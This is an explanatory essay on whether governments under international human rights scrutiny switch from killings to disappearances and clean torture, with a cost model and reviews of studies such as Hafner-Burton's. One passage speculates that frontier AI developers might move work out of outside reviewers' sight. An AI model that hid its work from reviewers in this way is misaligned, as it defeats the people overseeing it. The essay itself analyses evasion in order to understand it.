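# Do Governments Under International Scrutiny Switch to Abuses That Are Harder to See, and Could AI Development Do the Same?

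## What does it mean to swap a visible abuse for a hidden one?

The United Nations, foreign governments, campaign groups and journalists record how governments treat their citizens and publicly criticise those they find killing, torturing or unlawfully detaining people. A criticised government may stop, carry on as before, or pursue the same end by a method its critics are less likely to notice. Tactical substitution means using less of an abuse that outsiders are watching and more of another that serves the same purpose.

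The usual example is a move from killing to forced disappearance. Soldiers who shoot a trade unionist leave a body, which a doctor can examine and a reporter can photograph. If they instead take the trade unionist away in an unmarked car and the interior ministry denies all knowledge, the government has still got rid of an opponent, and its record on killings improves. The Conversation's *Forced disappearances are on the rise*, a summary of research by Rodwan Abouharb and Caroline Payne, explains that rulers can deny the disappearances while advertising their progress on abuses that leave ample evidence. In the underlying article, *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the strategic shift* (2015), the two researchers found that governments that had joined a UN-monitored treaty on civil liberties were more likely than others to make this switch. A pattern across countries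 can't show what any one minister intended, but criminals have found the same advantage. According to Global Initiative, a group that studies organised crime, gangs use disappearances partly because they keep homicide records low.

A hidden abuse is one that outside monitors are unlikely to detect, prove or attribute to the government. Failure at any of these steps can keep it off the record. Attribution is the easiest to overlook. *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook* (Haschke, 2025) instructs the people who score countries for the widely used PTS dataset to leave out any violation they cannot trace to agents of the state, however well documented the injury.

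### Four violations and the traces they leave

Research on repression concentrates on physical integrity violations, meaning killing, torture, forced disappearance and political imprisonment by the state or its agents. CIRIGHTS, one of the main datasets, scores countries on each of the four. The Quality of Government Institute (QoG) publishes the dataset's definitions.

QoG's *Extrajudicial Killing* defines extrajudicial killing as killing by government officials without due process of law. The definition includes murders by private groups at the government's instigation and deaths from torture, but excludes combat deaths and the lawful death penalty. The victim's body is evidence that can contradict an official account. Haschke's codebook reproduces a US State Department account of Stepan Tsymbal, a 19-year-old Russian conscript who died on a military base in 2019. His family reported that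 his unit first attributed the death to a heart attack, although someone had taped his arms and legs together and wrapped a plastic bag around his head.

Torture is the deliberate infliction of extreme pain by officials or at their instigation, and QoG's *Prevalence of Torture by Government Authorities* counts mental pain as well as physical. The evidence is a living person's scars, fractures or testimony, and much of it fades. Clean torture uses methods that leave few or no lasting marks, so a doctor may find nothing to photograph. The Istanbul Protocol, the international guidelines for investigating torture, warns examiners not to treat missing physical evidence as a sign that no torture took place, because such acts "frequently leave no marks or permanent scars", as quoted in Physicians for Human Rights' *Istanbul Protocol Standards for Medical Documentation of Torture and Medical Ethics*.

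Political imprisonment leaves the most records, because the state enters prisoners in a prison register and usually charges and tries them. QoG's *Political Imprisonment* defines it as incarceration for speech, non-violent opposition, religious belief or practice, or membership of a group. A government can hardly hide that it holds such a prisoner in an ordinary jail, so it disputes the reason instead. The definition comes with a warning that governments routinely call all opposition movements "terrorist".

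Forced disappearance is detention by the state, or with its consent, followed by refusal to admit it or to say where the person is. It is meant to leave no trace. According to the University of Michigan's *Enforced Disappearances*, lawyers in Chile were the first to recognise it as a distinct human rights problem, in the 1970s, after some of their clients vanished while supposedly still in the custody of the security forces. Authorities sometimes investigate, but according to UN Geneva's *Celebrating the 20-Year Legacy of the International Convention* (2026), they rarely succeed because the state took part in the crime or evidence is lacking.

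Disappearance can also conceal another violation. Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Human Rights Law Must Recognize Short-Term Enforced Disappearances* reports that security forces in Venezuela held people in secret for about five days on average, then released them or brought them before a judge. One reason was to hide evidence of torture. In other cases, the authorities could not process a detainee within the legal 48 hours and told nobody where the person was. Two UN expert bodies have declared that no period is too short to count as a forced disappearance, though the statute of the International Criminal Court still refers to "a prolonged period of time".

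When someone is disappeared, the family knows within days but lacks proof of who took the person and what happened next. The abuse is therefore hidden in the second and third senses, proof and attribution, far more than in the first. Disappearances also don't protect the perpetrators for ever. The 1998 indictment of General Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, was based on disappearances. Under the convention whose anniversary UN Geneva was marking, the time limit for prosecution starts to run only when someone finds the missing person, so the case stays open as long as the body stays buried.

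In the statistics, though, hiding abuses improves a government's score immediately. According to QoG's *Prevalence of Enforced Disappearance*, CIRIGHTS gives its best score on disappearances both to countries where they "have not occurred" and to countries where they are "unreported". It scores the other three violations in the same way. QoG's *Physical Integrity Rights* adds the four scores into a single index, so a government that hid every disappearance would score the same as one that had committed none, if their other scores were equal.

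### Who watches

The Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments, was the UN body that criticised governments most prominently. It could pass resolutions condemning a country. The Human Rights Council replaced it in 2006 and in October 2007 deplored the violence against peaceful demonstrators in Myanmar. Critics of both bodies complain that abusive governments have sat on them.

The UN's treaty bodies are ten committees of independent experts, each attached to one human rights treaty, and they mostly examine reports that governments write about themselves. The Committee on Enforced Disappearances has ten members and covers the 78 countries that had ratified its convention by February 2026. It can also ask a state to search for a particular person at once. By March 2026 it had registered 2,239 of these urgent requests, closed 546 of them (about a quarter) because the person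 had been located, and visited three countries. A separate Working Group, which the UN set up in 1980, takes cases from any country. By September 2017 it had 45,120 active cases from 91 states.

Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, the two best-known campaign groups, publish yearly surveys of the world, and Amnesty also issues press releases and longer background reports as events demand. How much they publish about a country is a poor guide to how bad its abuses are. Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones*, a 2008 study of 145 countries, found that in 2000 only three of the eleven countries with the worst terror scores were among Amnesty's ten most frequent targets, a list that included the United Kingdom and the United States.

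The US State Department's annual human rights reports are supposed to cover countries evenly. Freedom House's *Assessing the Damage* traces them to 1970s legislation and dates the first to 1977. They matter beyond Washington because researchers use them to score countries. The CIRIGHTS definitions refer to them, and the Political Terror Scale bases one score on them and two others on the Amnesty and Human Rights Watch surveys.

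All of these monitors get most of their facts from local groups. The State Department's 2019 report on Turkey, for instance, relied on the Human Rights Association, a Turkish organisation, for its figure of 840 complaints of abuse by security forces in eleven months, 422 of them alleging torture and inhuman treatment. The research on Venezuela came out of a partnership with a local group, Foro Penal. In Chile, the Vicaría de la Solidaridad filed court petitions on behalf of the missing, and Bell's *Documenting Dictatorship* describes how its staff used deliberately bureaucratic language to record who had been detained, disappeared or killed after the 1973 coup. If a government shuts such a group down, monitors in Geneva, London and Washington also lose their main source of information about the country.

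### What criticism can cost a government

Naming and shaming is public criticism of a government by the UN, other states, campaign groups or the press, meant to change its conduct. A press release or magazine article carries no penalty, and Hafner-Burton notes that campaign groups and the media have no authority over states. Any harm to the government comes from how others respond. In openDemocracy's *Shaming and blaming*, the political scientists Amanda Murdie and David Davis write that rights groups help domestic campaigners and press other states and international organisations to join in. A government may then lose aid or trade, or face a more confident opposition at home.

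After General Sani Abacha seized power in Nigeria in 1993, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch asked Western governments to punish his regime and asked consumers to press oil companies to stop drilling there. The UN General Assembly repeatedly called for the release of political prisoners. Abacha issued a video and a book, "Not in Our Character", that blamed Nigeria's bad image on foreign propaganda. His government also held local elections and staged rallies that were supposed to look spontaneous. These efforts suggest that the regime cared about the criticism. Yet the security forces kept jailing and torturing critics, and according to Hafner-Burton the terror got worse.

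It is unclear whether criticism generally works. Using data on more than 400 rights-group activities aimed at governments, Murdie and Davis found that it does, but only under certain conditions. Snyder (2019) judges the findings mixed and the causes hard to separate. UChicago News' *When does shaming work* describes how leaders risk little by condemning an adversary and more by condemning an ally, although allies are more likely to listen. Much of the recorded criticism was therefore never likely to help.

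### Four things that look alike

If the recorded pattern of abuse in a country changes after a year of criticism, at least four things could have happened, and only the first is a swap of one abuse for another.

In tactical substitution, a government replaces one method of abuse with another. Swapping a visible abuse for a hidden one is the special case in which the new method is also harder to detect, prove or attribute. In an invented example, a country's police shoot forty union organisers in a year and draw a UN resolution. The next year they shoot five, and thirty-five others disappear after leaving for work. The new method is not always more secret. Hafner-Burton cites Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe, where the government responded to foreign pressure by holding elections, then sent its agents to beat opponents and voters in plain view.

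Displacement keeps the method of abuse the same but moves it to a place, time or agent that is not being watched. For example, if foreign observers start visiting police stations in a capital, officers might stop beating suspects there and instead drive them to a town an hour away to beat them. Measurement rules can make displacement easier. The Political Terror Scale counts only violations inside a state's own borders, so Russia's 2019 score does not include the killing of Zelimkhan Khangoshvili in Berlin, which German prosecutors attributed to Russian intelligence.

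Abuse can also worsen across the board after criticism, without one kind replacing another. For example, a president might read a damning report, decide that foreigners are stirring up a revolt, and order a crackdown in which shootings, arrests, torture and disappearances all increase. The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in Public Seminar that shaming often provokes this kind of backlash. Hafner-Burton suggests one route, in which publicity encourages the domestic opposition and a frightened leader strikes before it can organise. Someone who looked only at the figures for disappearances would see them rise after criticism and might well mistake the general worsening for substitution.

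Finally, a reporting effect is a change in recorded abuse caused by better or worse monitoring, with no change in conduct. For example, a lawyers' group might open an office in the north of a country and log 200 torture complaints, up from 20, even though the police are behaving exactly as they did the year before.

Changes in reporting can make a government's record look better as well as worse. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Rights Report Mixes Facts, Deception, Political Spin* (2025), the human rights reports that the State Department published in August 2025 left out several categories of abuse that had been standard in earlier editions. According to WGCU's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights* (2025), the entry on El Salvador dropped its references to poor prison conditions and stated that there were "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses".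 These edits made El Salvador's record look better, whether or not its prisons had improved.

The same doubt applies to evidence that seems to favour substitution. The number of countries with 50 or more forced disappearances rose from 12 in 2012 to 19 in 2015, and an article in The Conversation takes this as a sign that the practice is spreading. But the same article credits activists on social media with documenting abuses that would once have gone unnoticed, and more documentation would push the count up even if no government had changed its behaviour. Separating a real increase from better documentation requires statistical analysis of the monitors as well as the governments.

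Critics need to know which of the four has occurred because the remedies conflict. If it is substitution, they should widen the list of abuses they watch, and if it is displacement, they need observers in more places. If criticism is making everything worse, more criticism will do harm. If only the reporting has changed, there may be no new conduct to respond to.

The question has recently come up for AI as well. Voluntary pledges on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, rely on outside reviewers, who can judge only the work they can see. If only that work is criticized, a developer or a government might move some of it out of reviewers' sight. This is a conjecture, and the human rights evidence supports it only by analogy.

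## Why would pressure on one abuse increase another?

A government that wants to silence an opposition leader usually has several ways to do it. Each takes money, staff and some political risk, and foreign criticism makes the methods that foreigners notice less attractive. Enough criticism can lead the government to switch to a less visible method that it had rejected as too much trouble.

### A model with two tactics

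The model below is an illustration. Its numbers are arbitrary, and nobody has measured them for a real government.

A government has an aim worth B to it, and any of several tactics would achieve that aim. Carrying out tactic i costs cᵢ. With probability pᵢ, outsiders detect the abuse, prove it and trace it to the state, and the government then suffers a penalty S, such as lost aid or a bolder opposition. The expected cost of tactic i is therefore cᵢ + pᵢS. The government picks the tactic with the lowest expected cost, or uses none of them if even that cost exceeds B.

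Suppose that B is 1.7. Shooting opponents costs 1 to carry out, and outsiders catch it 80% of the time (p = 0.8). Making them disappear costs 1.5, because it takes secret cells and staff who keep quiet, but outsiders catch it only 10% of the time (p = 0.1). When S is zero, the government shoots. As S rises, the expected cost of shooting climbs eight times as fast as that of disappearance, and the two are equal when

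S = (1.5 − 1) / (0.8 − 0.1) ≈ 0.71.

Above that penalty the government switches to disappearances. It stops only when 1.5 + 0.1S reaches 1.7, at S = 2.

Now suppose monitors learn to catch 60% of disappearances. The government would then prefer disappearance to shooting only if S were above 2.5, where the burden of either tactic would exceed 3, far more than the aim is worth. So it never uses disappearance. It keeps shooting people until S reaches 0.875, where the burden of shooting, 1 + 0.8S, equals the aim's value of 1.7, and then all abuse stops.

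| Penalty S | Cost of shooting | Cost of disappearance (10% caught) | Government's choice | Cost of disappearance (60% caught) | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | Shoot | 1.50 | Shoot |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.55 | Shoot | 1.80 | Shoot |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.58 | Disappear | 1.98 | Shoot |
| 1.5 | 2.20 | 1.65 | Disappear | 2.40 | Stop |
| 2.2 | 2.76 | 1.72 | Stop | 2.82 | Stop |

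When outsiders catch few disappearances, moderate criticism makes the government switch to them, and anyone counting only bodies would record the switch as a success. A heavier penalty or better detection can end the abuse. Shooting stops being worthwhile at a penalty of S = 0.875, and disappearances also stop being worthwhile at that penalty once outsiders catch about 23% of them, so detection doesn't have to reach 60%. At S = 0.8, however, better detection sends the government back from disappearances to shooting, and the shooting ends only if the penalty rises a little further.

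How much a government values its aim matters as much as the penalty. A government that values it at 1.55 gives up shooting at S ≈ 0.69, just before disappearance becomes the preferable method, and so never switches. One that values it at 2 switches to disappearances and continues them until S = 5. The same UN resolution could therefore lead one government to stop its abuses and another to hide them.

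### Where the idea comes from

Political scientists have applied similar reasoning to the opponents of governments. Lichbach (1987), in *Deterrence or Escalation?*, used it to explain why studies had found that repression sometimes reduces dissent and sometimes increases it. Lichbach argued that if a government represses peaceful protest more harshly, an opposition group will protest less and use violence more, and that whether total dissent rises or falls depends on what concessions the government offers. Moore (1998), in *Repression and Dissent*, tested this on data from Peru and Sri Lanka, following the order of events instead of adding them up by year. The data supported Lichbach's theory but not two rival theories, one based on regime type and the other on a delayed reaction to repression.

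Moore (2000), in *The Repression of Dissent*, argued that states switch from repression to accommodation, or the reverse, when their last response meets with more protest. The behavior of the Peruvian and Sri Lankan governments from 1955 to 1991 fitted this well.

In the model above, the government's only alternative to abuse is to give up. Suppose instead that it could negotiate with its opponents and come out 0.2 ahead. Once S reached about 0.63, it would abandon shooting and negotiate. It would never turn to disappearances, which at that penalty would leave it only about 0.14 ahead. The prospect of a tolerable settlement can thus have the same effect as a heavier penalty.

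*Protest, Deterrence and Escalation*, a 2009 paper, argues that Lichbach's theory and Moore's later one each let only one side choose, although protesters and governments respond to each other. The two-tactic model has the same defect, because its critics never react. Real monitors may notice that people are vanishing and start looking for them, which would raise the chance of detection after the switch.

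Economists know a close relative of the problem from the study of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so teachers who respond to the bonus will neglect curiosity and creative thinking. If teachers don't mind financial risk, the best bonus for a unit of tested learning works out as

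v₁ − k·v₂,

where v₁ is the value of one more unit of tested learning, v₂ is the value of one more unit of untested learning, and k is the amount of untested learning that teachers sacrifice for each extra unit of tested learning. If both values are 1 and k is 0.6, the bonus should be 0.4, although the tested learning is worth 1. If k is 1, there should be no bonus at all. A teacher can also corrupt the measure itself. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own performance rating.

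Critics who penalise only the abuses they can measure may distort a government's conduct in the same way, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of weaker incentives doesn't apply here. A school can drop the bonus because most teachers will teach reasonably well on a flat salary, whereas a government that faces no penalty will, at least in the model, keep shooting people.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer who can't measure performance well can restrict what else the employee may do. They therefore expect a bureaucrat on a fixed salary to face tighter limits on personal business during working hours than a salesperson on commission. The equivalent for a police force might be a rule that officers may hold detainees only in registered cells. If enforced, the rule would make disappearances harder to carry out, even in cases that monitors never discovered.

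Public scrutiny can also distort a government's choices when it is trying to protect people. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models a government that divides its resources between defences against particular kinds of attack, which voters can see, and general work against terrorism, which they can't. Screening airline passengers would be a visible defence, and infiltrating a terrorist cell would be hidden work. Terrorists switch between kinds of attack, so a defence against one kind is worth less than it looks. A government that wants re-election still spends more on visible defences than is best for security.

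The distortion is particularly severe when terrorists have many tactics to choose from, and having many methods causes a similar problem in the model of repression. Suppose the government discovers a third method that costs 1.6 to carry out and that outsiders catch 2% of the time. It will switch from disappearances to the new method at S = 1.25 and keep using it until S = 5. Critics who close off one hidden abuse may gain little if the security forces know several others.

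### When a switch is unlikely

The model assumes that critics concentrate on one tactic. If outsiders caught 80% of disappearances as well as 80% of shootings, disappearance would be 0.5 worse for the government than shooting at every penalty, and no amount of criticism would make it attractive. Scrutiny can be uneven because critics have not targeted a violation or because they find it harder to monitor. *Testing for Negative Spillovers* (Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons, 2021) uses "counteraction" for the claim that governments respond to pressure with either kind of violation.

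If disappearances are merely harder to monitor, a large enough penalty still ends them. But if critics never penalise disappearances, even when they know about them, the cost of the method stays at 1.5. That is below 1.7, so no penalty for shooting will stop the government from making people disappear.

The argument also assumes that one tactic can replace another. Fariss and Schnakenberg (2012), in *Measuring Mutual Dependence Between State Repressive Actions*, point out that this depends on each tactic's purpose. Killing and political imprisonment both remove an influential opponent, so more of one may mean less of the other. Governments mainly use torture to extract information or intimidate, so it is a poor replacement for killing.

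Abuses can even support each other. Jailing journalists makes it less likely that anyone will report a massacre, and almost any kind of repression makes people more afraid to retaliate for other abuses. In the model, one abuse lowers p or S for another. The two then tend to rise together, and pressure that ends one can reduce the other. For example, if police torture suspects to get the names of people to kill, ending the killing removes one reason for the torture.

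Fariss and Schnakenberg looked for both patterns in scores for 13 rights in 195 countries from 1981 to 2006, taken from CIRI, the forerunner of the CIRIGHTS dataset. For each right, they recorded whether a country's violations were at least moderate and whether they were extreme, which gave them 26 yes-or-no variables. For each pair of variables in each year, they calculated how much more or less likely a country was to commit one violation if it also committed the other. A lower likelihood would suggest that the two replace each other.

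On average 97.8% of the pairs were positive and 2.2% negative, and the negative share never rose above 4.9% in any year. At extreme levels, killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment never replaced one another. The abuses also tended to follow each other. In simulations based on the data, the chance of extreme torture was 0.28 when the most closely related right the country had violated the year before was the right not to be killed, and 0.18 when it was freedom of association. *The diversity of repression*, which uses data on individual events, similarly reports that more repressive states use a wider range of tactics and do not specialise in a few brutal ones.

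This is good evidence that governments that commit one grave abuse usually commit others, but weaker evidence about how they respond to criticism. The calculations compare all countries in a given year without separating governments under pressure from the rest. The scores are also coarse, with three levels for each right. A government that cut its killings from 400 to 200 and raised its disappearances from 10 to 200 could well receive the worst score on both. It would then count as a country where the two abuses occur together, even though it had just replaced some killings with disappearances.

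Support between abuses also complicates the advice to improve detection, because a government can respond to better monitoring by attacking the monitors. If closing newspapers cut the chance that outsiders catch a shooting from 80% to 30%, it would lower the expected penalty for the shooting by 0.5S, which is 0.1 when S is 0.2 and 0.4 when S is 0.8. Censorship therefore becomes more valuable as criticism becomes more damaging. Oechslin (2023), in *Open-Source Information and Repression*, finds a related result by modeling a government that wants re-election while digital traces of its misconduct accumulate. If the checks on its power are weak, the government increases hidden repression of free speech, and voters end up knowing less about it than before.

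### Weak control and frightened leaders

After a wave of criticism, a country might hold fairer elections while its police torture as many people as before, or more. Hafner-Burton found a similar pattern statistically and suggests strategic substitution as one explanation, meaning that the government deliberately exchanges one abuse for another. Two other explanations don't require a deliberate exchange.

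One explanation is the government's limited capacity to control its agents. The model has a single decision-maker who controls every tactic and bears every penalty, but many police officers and prison guards work without much oversight from the capital. A president under pressure can get a new election law passed and still be unable to change how a sergeant questions suspects in a provincial station. Foreign governments may cut aid to the president's budget, but the sergeant's chance of being punished stays close to zero. The law improves while the beatings continue, and from abroad it can look as if the government had replaced electoral abuses with beatings.

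Nigeria after the dictatorship is an example. Olusegun Obasanjo, who won the presidency after General Abacha's death, opened investigations into past abuses, dismissed senior military and customs officials and began to restructure the police. Freedom House recorded large improvements in political rights. Yet almost 1,000 people died within a few months of the transition, mainly in ethnic and local fighting that the new government could not stop.

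A government's limited capacity to control its agents better explains why an abuse continues than why it increases. It also explains some abuses better than others. A guard can beat a prisoner without instructions, but a campaign of disappearances usually needs places to hold people, colleagues who stay silent and officials who issue denials. Weak control is therefore not the most natural explanation when killings fall and disappearances rise in the same year. Leaders who could discipline the police may also claim weak control as an excuse.

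The other explanation is provocation, in which criticism encourages an opposition that the state then represses. The model holds the value of the aim fixed, but a leader who faces a more confident opposition has more to gain from crushing it. At S = 2.2, a government with an aim worth 1.7 has stopped all abuse. If the same criticism brings crowds into the streets and raises the aim's value to 2, disappearances become worthwhile again because they cost 1.72.

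Hafner-Burton expects this mainly around elections, independence movements and territorial disputes, when the opposition is most threatening. Before parliamentary elections in Ethiopia, for instance, the authorities intensified their torture, imprisonment and harassment of critics. Publicity about another country can have the same effect. In 1998, Nigerians watched mass demonstrations bring down Indonesia's President Suharto and took encouragement for their own protests, which security forces met with gunfire. Publicity can also lead to more abuse if armed groups stage attacks to get attention and the state retaliates.

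Provocation and substitution differ in what should happen to the abuse that critics named. If a frightened government is lashing out, that abuse should rise or at least hold steady along with the others, whereas a switch requires it to fall. The difference is harder to see when both happen at once. A growing opposition gives the government more people to repress, which can push killings back up to their old level even as the government moves some of its repression into secret cells.

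Limited capacity is even harder to separate from strategy. Hafner-Burton acknowledges that the statistics can't distinguish the two in a given country, and that case studies have found examples of each. Nigeria had both within a few years. Abacha held local elections while his forces terrorised voters. Obasanjo later passed new laws and reformed part of the political system, but could not disarm citizens or calm the ethnic and religious tensions behind the violence.

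## Do criticised governments switch from killing to disappearance and torture?

Abacha's government in Nigeria offered reform while using terror, but it is a poor example of a government hiding its abuses. Its forces shot protesters dead, and in 1995, despite American and European pressure, it hanged the novelist Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others who had campaigned against the damage that oil companies were doing to the Niger Delta. A switch from killing to disappearance or torture means, more specifically, that criticism causes killings to fall and the other abuse to rise. Several researchers have found a rise in disappearance or torture, but fewer have found a fall in killings in the same data, and nobody has established whether criticism is the cause.

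### Disappearance as a way to avoid blame

Governments made people disappear before the UN existed to criticise them. The Conversation traces the modern practice to the Night and Fog decree, under which the Nazis secretly removed people during the Second World War. The decree's main purpose was to frighten occupied populations, not to escape blame. The regime believed that silence about a prisoner's fate would frighten people more than a prison sentence.

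Argentina is the usual example of a deliberate switch to disappearance. After General Pinochet's coup in Chile in September 1973, soldiers held thousands of prisoners in Santiago's National Stadium, in view of the foreign press. Argentina's generals, who took power in March 1976, are commonly said to have learned from the outcry over Chile to detain and kill their opponents in secret. The timing fits, but Chile's security forces were also making people disappear by then, so the generals may have copied Chile's method. The two governments certainly cooperated. *Addressing the Continuing Phenomenon of Enforced Disappearances*, a briefing from the think tank CSIS, describes Operation Condor, in which Argentina, Chile and six other South American governments shared intelligence on dissidents to make them disappear across borders.

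The UN's Working Group has received more than 59,000 cases of disappearance since 1980, of which more than 46,000 remain open, according to CSIS. The true total must be far higher, because the Working Group knows only of cases that someone files. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, attributes 102,000 disappearances to the Syrian regime between 2011 and 2021 alone, and Amnesty estimates at least 60,000 in Sri Lanka since the 1980s. A truth commission estimated that up to 45,000 people disappeared in Guatemala's 36-year civil war. The practice also continues on a smaller scale against people whom outsiders notice. JURIST's *A quiet twilight* (2026) counts more than 137 missing journalists worldwide, a third of them victims of forced disappearance.

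The largest of these numbers come from civil wars, in which governments also killed openly and on a large scale. The wish to avoid foreign criticism may have played some part in Syria or Guatemala, but the numbers alone are not evidence that it did. To find out, researchers have to compare governments that came under pressure with governments that did not.

### What followed criticism in 145 countries

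Hafner-Burton made the first global comparison of this kind, using data from 1975 to 2000. She measured Amnesty's criticism by the number of press releases and background reports it issued on a country in a year, which was nineteen for Iran in 2000. She measured criticism in the Western press by the average number of articles about human rights in the country in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and UN criticism by whether the Commission on Human Rights passed a resolution against the country. A combined index from 0 to 3 counts how many of the three criticised a country in a given year, and its average is just under one.

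Two scores measure how governments behaved, and higher is worse on both. The political terror score runs from 0 to 8 and adds up the four CIRI scores for physical integrity violations, each from 0 to 2. The score for violations of political rights, such as rigged elections and bans on parties, comes from Freedom House and runs from 0 to 6. The analysis relates each year's score to the previous year's criticism, controlling for the country's earlier scores, treaty memberships, democracy, income, population and wars.

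The three-source index had no clear effect on the combined terror score, but two of the four abuses got worse after criticism. Each extra source of criticism was associated with a rise of 0.047 in the torture score and 0.029 in the disappearance score. The p-values, which give the chance of an estimate at least this large if there were no real relationship, were 0.006 and 0.017. A country that went from no criticism to criticism from all three sources would score about 0.14 of a point worse on torture and 0.09 worse on disappearance. On these three-grade scales, that is roughly equivalent to one in seven such countries getting a full grade worse on torture and one in eleven on disappearance. These changes are small, but a single grade can cover a great many victims.

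If governments were replacing killing with disappearance, the killing score should have fallen, but it did not. The estimates for killing and political imprisonment were also positive, though too imprecise to be significant, and the increase in killing was close to significant (p = 0.051) in an alternative model designed for ranked grades. Among criticised countries, those that had joined the UN Convention against Torture were more likely than the others to kill more people afterwards. This contradicts the idea that governments were hiding abuse, because killing more people would do little to make a government look better to torture monitors.

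Hafner-Burton does report an improvement in political rights. The study therefore describes governments that offer an election law or a local vote while continuing terror, as in Nigeria, and it provides little evidence on whether governments switch from killing to disappearance. The evidence for the improvement is weak. Over the whole sample, the estimate is in the direction of improvement (−0.019 per source) but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It becomes significant in a smaller set of forty countries with complete data from 1984 to 2000, where criticised governments in the Americas and Asia reduced their violations of political rights and increased terror. When the analysis compares each country only with its own record in other years, the improvement in political rights disappears in every region, while the increase in terror in the Americas remains.

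Five years after the criticism, terror was still about 0.2 of a point higher and violations of political rights about 0.07 lower, although the second figure just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. After ten years, neither effect was clear.

The harder problem is that critics choose their targets. If Amnesty writes more about countries that are already sliding into violence, criticism will come before violence without causing it. The standard remedy is to find an instrument, meaning something that affects how much criticism a country gets but has no other connection with how it treats its citizens. Hafner-Burton used two for the terror model, the number of people in a country's armed forces and the share of votes it fails to cast in the UN General Assembly. But the size of an army may affect repression in ways other than through the press coverage it attracts, and the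 two instruments together predict criticism badly. They score 6.78 on a common test of instrument strength, below even the most lenient published threshold of 7.25 (the strictest is 19.93). The resulting estimate for terror, 0.166, is smaller than its own margin of error, and Hafner-Burton warns readers to treat the terror results with particular caution. The political-rights model adds American military aid and development aid as instruments and passes the test at 21.5. In that model, criticism is associated with fewer violations, but the result falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

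Strezhnev and colleagues later re-ran the main Amnesty models. They restricted both outcomes to 1984 to 2001 and fixed gaps in the population figures, which raised the sample for the terror model from 1,828 to 2,173 country-years. They found no significant improvement in political rights, so part of their objection is that there was no evident reform for governments to offset. Terror increased significantly only when they controlled for one earlier year of terror instead of three, and they thought that version less reliable because Amnesty probably reacts to trends that build up over several years. They did not re-run the separate models for torture and disappearance, so those two estimates remain the strongest part of the 2008 study, though the same doubt about how critics choose their targets applies to them.

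A criticised government may use more terror than it did the year before but, because of the criticism, less than it would have used otherwise. Hafner-Burton mentions the Israeli army's relative restraint during the Palestinian Intifada as an example. A regression cannot measure the abuses a government refrained from committing. The study also leaves open, for each country, whether leaders chose terror or merely failed to stop it.

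### When critics name one abuse

Researchers can't tell from an index that combines all criticism whether condemning killings in particular pushes a government towards other abuses. Jacqueline DeMeritt and Courtenay Conrad (2019) tested this most directly, by recording which physical integrity violations the UN's human rights body condemned in each country and then looking for cases in which one violation fell while another rose.

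DeMeritt and Conrad used probit models, which estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event, in this case a drop in one violation together with an increase in another. When the UN criticised a government for one physical integrity violation, that violation tended to fall and others tended to rise. A government that cut one abuse could increase as many as three others. The shares of switches they report for each new abuse add up to 131%, or about 1.3 rising abuses for every falling one.

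Their explanation combines the two-tactic model with provocation. In it, criticism of killing makes only killing less attractive to a government, but also shows discontented citizens that others share their view, so the government feels more need for repression. Governments do seem to notice such criticism. When the Philippine press reported in 2017 that the Human Rights Council had condemned the country for extrajudicial killings, the government disputed the charge both at the UN and at home.

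This is closer to a demonstration of tactical substitution than anything in the 2008 study, because the same model shows both the fall in one abuse and the rise in another. DeMeritt and Conrad still acknowledge several gaps. They hesitate to call their results causal and describe them as evidence of a correlation between criticism and substitution. Their models also treat each possible switch as independent of the others, although a government's decision to kill less and torture more may well be tied to its decision to imprison more.

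A more serious problem is that the UN seldom criticises one abuse by itself. Of the country-years in which it condemned at least one of the four physical integrity violations, only 17% involved a single violation. If the UN condemns both killing and torture in a country, and the next year killing falls and torture rises, the government has switched to an abuse that was also under criticism, so it can't have switched to escape the UN's attention. The clearest tests of the theory are therefore the country-years in which the UN condemned a single violation.

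DeMeritt and Conrad argue that their data should understate any effect of UN condemnation, because the UN mostly condemns the worst governments, which are the least likely to change. That is a fair argument about the fall in the condemned abuse. It is less convincing about the rise in other abuses, because a government that is turning more repressive will attract criticism and commit more of every abuse. Timing could also mislead. If the UN condemns killings after an exceptionally bloody year, the next year will probably be less bloody with or without a resolution, and the drop will look like a response.

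An earlier study by the same two researchers, from 2014, found that political rights got worse when the UN criticised governments specifically for torture. Hafner-Burton had found the reverse, with political rights improving and terror growing. Both results could be true, since a government criticised for torture might ban opposition parties while one under general criticism might hold an election. Strezhnev and colleagues raise the simpler possibility that the UN singles out countries where torture is already severe and perhaps worsening, and that these countries would have restricted their citizens' rights anyway.

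### Joining a treaty as a form of exposure

A government can also invite scrutiny by joining a human rights treaty. In *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the strategic shift*, Payne and Abouharb found that members of the Covenant, which protects life, liberty, fair trial, speech and association, were more likely to move from killing to disappearance.

Of all the studies, theirs comes closest to the popular idea of the switch, because it treats disappearance as a substitute for killing. The recent examples in The Conversation are weaker support. They include scores of disappearances in Bangladesh, at least 1,700 people missing in Egypt since 2015, and the spread of the practice in Pakistan from conflict areas to bloggers and activists elsewhere. The reports show that these members of the covenant make people disappear, but not that police in Cairo or Dhaka would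 otherwise have shot the same people.

Such comparisons are difficult mainly because countries decide whether and when to join. Suppose a government joins as it is winning a civil war. Massacres decline because the fighting does, while the secret police go on rounding up suspected rebels. The records would show killings falling and disappearances rising soon after the country joined, though the treaty caused neither change. Membership is also only a rough guide to a government's intentions. North Korea is among the 173 countries that Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, counts in the covenant. Nigeria joined in July 1993, four months before Abacha seized power, so a comparison would attribute his conduct to a treaty that an earlier government had accepted. The remaining non-members are now a small and unusual group to compare with.

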